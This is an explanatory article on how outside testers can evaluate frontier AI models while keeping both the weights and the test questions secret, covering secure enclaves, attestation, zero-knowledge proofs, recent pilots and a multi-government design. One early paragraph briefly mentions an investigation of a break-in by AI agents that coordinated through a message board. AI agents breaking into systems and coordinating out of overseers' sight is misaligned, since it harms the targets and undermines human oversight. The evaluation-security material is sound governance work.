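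The same approach works for training data. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for such exchanges, worked with the research group EleutherAI on an outside test of a non-public training dataset. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* says the aim was to run custom safety tests without revealing sensitive information. Structured access protects the developer's information, but if the developer has to approve each program, it sees the tester's methods and often the questions.

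Testers who visit the developer can learn things they couldn't learn through an interface, such as what engineers did when they saw a warning sign, but the developer still sets the limits. When METR's researchers worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, they reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

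Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine training runs as well. It proposes that they work on machines the developer controls, with a limit on how fast data can leave. This would make it hard to take trade secrets in bulk, but the test questions would still be on the developer's computers. Visits also take a lot of staff time on both sides.

A neutral third party could keep both the model's weights and the test questions secret without new technology. *TRUCE* (2024) describes a trusted third party that receives both and runs the test itself. However, it would then hold a copy of the weights, which creates the same risk of theft as giving a copy to a government. The developer and every government involved would also have to agree on whom to trust.

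### How a secure enclave works

A **secure enclave** is a part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. The processor encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

Encryption alone wouldn't protect the questions if the enclave ran a program that sent them to the developer. Testers use **remote attestation** to check from a distance which program is running:

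1. As the software loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of each layer. This is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code.
2. The processor signs the fingerprints with a key based on secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip.
3. The tester supplies a random number that the signed report must contain. This stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
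4. The tester builds the same program from its published source code and compares fingerprints. If they match, the tester sends the questions, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which also need protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Nvidia's chips produce their own attestation reports. The hardware also encrypts the links between the main processor and the GPUs, and between the GPUs themselves.

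However, the code for running a model may itself be a trade secret. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations. Adding two lists of numbers is safe, for example, because it can't send data anywhere. A tester can then approve code without reading all of it.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined tried this in 2024 with a model and data that were not secret. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the pilot used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. The tester could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally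 want to hide. The pilot therefore showed that two organisations could follow the procedure, but not that they would trust it with anything valuable.

The next pilots used much larger models. In June 2026 Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave computing, described a test by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) say in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight GPUs. Pour Demain read the model's activations with vllm-lens, a free tool from UK AISI. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the pilot tested feasibility without a real secret to protect.

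In August, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first test in which each side kept information from the other. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had described as the cheapest and fastest model in its family. AVERI, a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, used questions that no model had processed before, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's institute then used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's answers.

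According to MINT Research, only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its test. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is.

The protection the pilot added for the questions was also incomplete in three ways. Google's engineers couldn't practically rebuild the model's software from open-source parts, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect or restrict. Outsiders can't fully reproduce Google's builds of the operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. The weights never left Google's cloud, so they were about as safe as before. The pilot still protected the questions better than an ordinary account, where routine logs could reveal them, because Google would have had to subvert the system deliberately to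 see them.

### What enclaves cost

Enclaves slow ordinary queries very little. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the extra time at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion.

The enclave slows a model down more when a tester reads its activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave added 33–38% to the running time with vllm-lens, the tool that reads activations, attached. Most of this comes from extra traffic between the main processor and the GPUs, which the hardware has to encrypt. But the tool slows a model down far more than the enclave does. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool and the enclave. A tester who wants activations can therefore expect a job in the enclave to take about five times as long as normal.

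Model size is a harder limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need 13 of these GPUs for the weights alone. Pour Demain's test shows that an enclave can span several GPUs in one machine, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described enclaves as limited to a single GPU in April 2026. Trask and colleagues list enclaves that span clusters of many machines as future work, and today's largest models may need such clusters.

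Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now people's time, because lawyers have to write agreements and engineers have to review code. More pilots should reduce the time needed, since later testers can reuse contracts and programs that others have already checked.

### Proving a result with mathematics

A **zero-knowledge proof** convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is which. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be

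$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx \text{1 in a million}$$

After 20 correct answers Ben can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

A developer can prove a test result in a similar way. It publishes a fingerprint of the weights, runs the model on the test, and attaches a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced the stated score. Checking the proof does not require trusting a chip maker or a cloud company. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on several real models with private weights.

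This also protects only one of the secrets. South and colleagues used public test inputs, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the developer sees the whole audit in this work. The amount of computation is another obstacle, because the proof has to cover all of the model's arithmetic. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token does roughly 200 billion operations per token, so the proof for a hacking run of 50 million tokens would have to cover about $10^{19}$ operations. No public demonstration appears to come anywhere near that size, so for now these proofs suit short tests of small models.

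*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes new hardware that could keep both secrets and reveal only the result. The hardware could also prove that a developer had run certain tests at regular intervals during training. That would help with models that a company never releases, but developers would have to install the hardware first.

| Method | Who can see the questions | Suitable tests | Main cost | Maturity |
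|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled interface | Tester and developer | Queries and fine-tuning; activations if the developer offers them | Developer's time to approve requests | Commercial use for fine-tuning |
| Visit to the developer | Usually both | Whatever the agreed scope allows, including records and interviews | Staff time on both sides | In use with private evaluators |
| Secure enclave | Only the tester, if the hardware and code are sound | Fixed question sets; activations | Legal agreements and code review | Pilots |
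| Zero-knowledge proof | Tester and developer | Short, fixed tests | Computing | Research |

### One enclave for three governments

Of these methods, only enclaves could let several governments test a model with secret questions without any government or go-between holding the weights. There is demand for this. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* says governments don't want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments.

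Suppose the British, French and Singaporean institutes each have 5,000 secret questions about biology, and a developer agrees to let them test an unreleased model. They could proceed like this:

1. The developer and the three institutes agree on one open-source test program. Each builds it separately and records its fingerprint.
2. A cloud company starts the enclave. Each of the four parties requests an attestation report and checks it. The host can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
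3. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the enclave loads them once. Each institute sends its encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the three sets separately and clears the model's working memory between them. It encrypts each set of answers with a key that only the institute concerned can use.
5. The enclave shuts down and destroys its keys, which makes any leftover data unreadable.

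The developer never sees the questions, and no institute sees the weights or another institute's questions or results. With a shared program, the four parties need only four approvals. If each brought its own code and the other three had to approve it, they would need 12.

The program should limit how much data can leave, in case a bug or a dishonest institute puts pieces of the weights in the results. Five thousand answers of 2,000 tokens each come to about 40 megabytes of text. A limit of 100 megabytes leaves plenty of room for them but is only 0.01% of the size of a model with a trillion one-byte weights. Activations wouldn't fit within that limit. If one layer produces 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, its activations for those answers would take up 160 gigabytes. The institutes would have to send their probes into the enclave and take out only the scores.

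One bug in a shared program could spoil all three results without producing the conflicting scores that exposed errors in the 2024 joint exercise. To guard against this, the institutes could first try the program on an open-weight model and compare the scores with those from their own software. Each institute could also grade its own set of answers.

The August pilot came fairly close to this design, since AVERI and Singapore's institute tested the same model with separate private prompts. The main new step would be for several governments and a developer to approve the same program at the same time.

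### Who has to be trustworthy?

The institutes would have to trust the companies that make the chips. Anyone with a copy of a chip's secret keys could fake an attestation report, and outsiders can't inspect the lowest layers of the chip's software. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that enclaves aren't meant to withstand attacks by the manufacturer or its supply chain, including attacks by states. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so France couldn't rely on an enclave on their chips to keep its test questions from the US government, even if the enclave is good enough to keep them from an AI company.

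An enclave's security also depends on who hosts it. ANSSI concludes that enclaves aren't secure enough against a hostile administrator making a targeted attack, and chip makers explicitly don't promise to stop physical attacks. Researchers have broken into earlier enclaves by deliberately causing faults and by measuring side effects of a computation, such as its timing. In large clusters, the timing of messages between GPUs might also reveal details of a model's design.

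For these reasons the developer shouldn't be the host, as Google was in the August pilot. ANSSI recommends dedicated hardware for users who can't trust a cloud provider. The four parties could put the machine in a locked room that nobody enters alone. Even then, the institutes should start with questions they could do without, because they can't make a leaked question secret again.

Code review is the easiest part to check. If someone substitutes a different program, one honest reviewer can expose the swap by building the real program and publishing its fingerprint, which won't match the substitute's. But matching fingerprints won't reveal a flaw that every reviewer missed.

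### What a sealed test can't settle

Attestation can show which model the enclave ran, but not which model customers will get. A developer could submit a cautious version and sell a more capable one. To rule this out, the developer would also have to run its product in enclaves and let outsiders compare the fingerprints. Anthropic has published design principles for running customers' requests in enclaves, so this is plausible. But the fingerprint would change with every update and wouldn't show whether the change mattered. The test would also miss the product's filters unless the developer loaded them into the test enclave too.

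Experts who attack a model's safeguards choose each question after reading the last answer, so they can't submit a sealed list of questions in advance. An enclave could host a live conversation over an encrypted connection, but then the developer couldn't tell whether someone was using a helpful-only model to plan a real attack. The parties could run an automatic monitor inside the enclave, or keep an encrypted log that can be opened only if both sides agree. Either would add a program to review, and the monitor might mistake legitimate hacking tests for misuse.

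Testing agents is even harder. UK AISI gave agents internet access in its cyber tests because real attackers have it, but an enclave with an open internet connection could leak both secrets. Testers could simulate a network inside the enclave, but the parties would then have much more code to check.

Enclaves weaken a developer's best reason for refusing deep access, the risk that testers might leak the weights. They don't help if the developer is worried about a bad result or a delayed release. Bucknall and colleagues point out that as long as testing is voluntary, developers who dislike a tester's terms "can simply walk away".

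The developer's home government could also refuse. If the three institutes put the enclave in London, an American developer would have to send its weights abroad, even if they were encrypted, and export law applies most clearly to weights. If they put it in Virginia, the US government could order the host to switch it off. The EU is better placed to insist, because the AI Office's legal power to demand access might well cover an enclave in Europe. A developer could still argue that its own servers were good enough, and the Commission would have to explain why its questions needed more protection.
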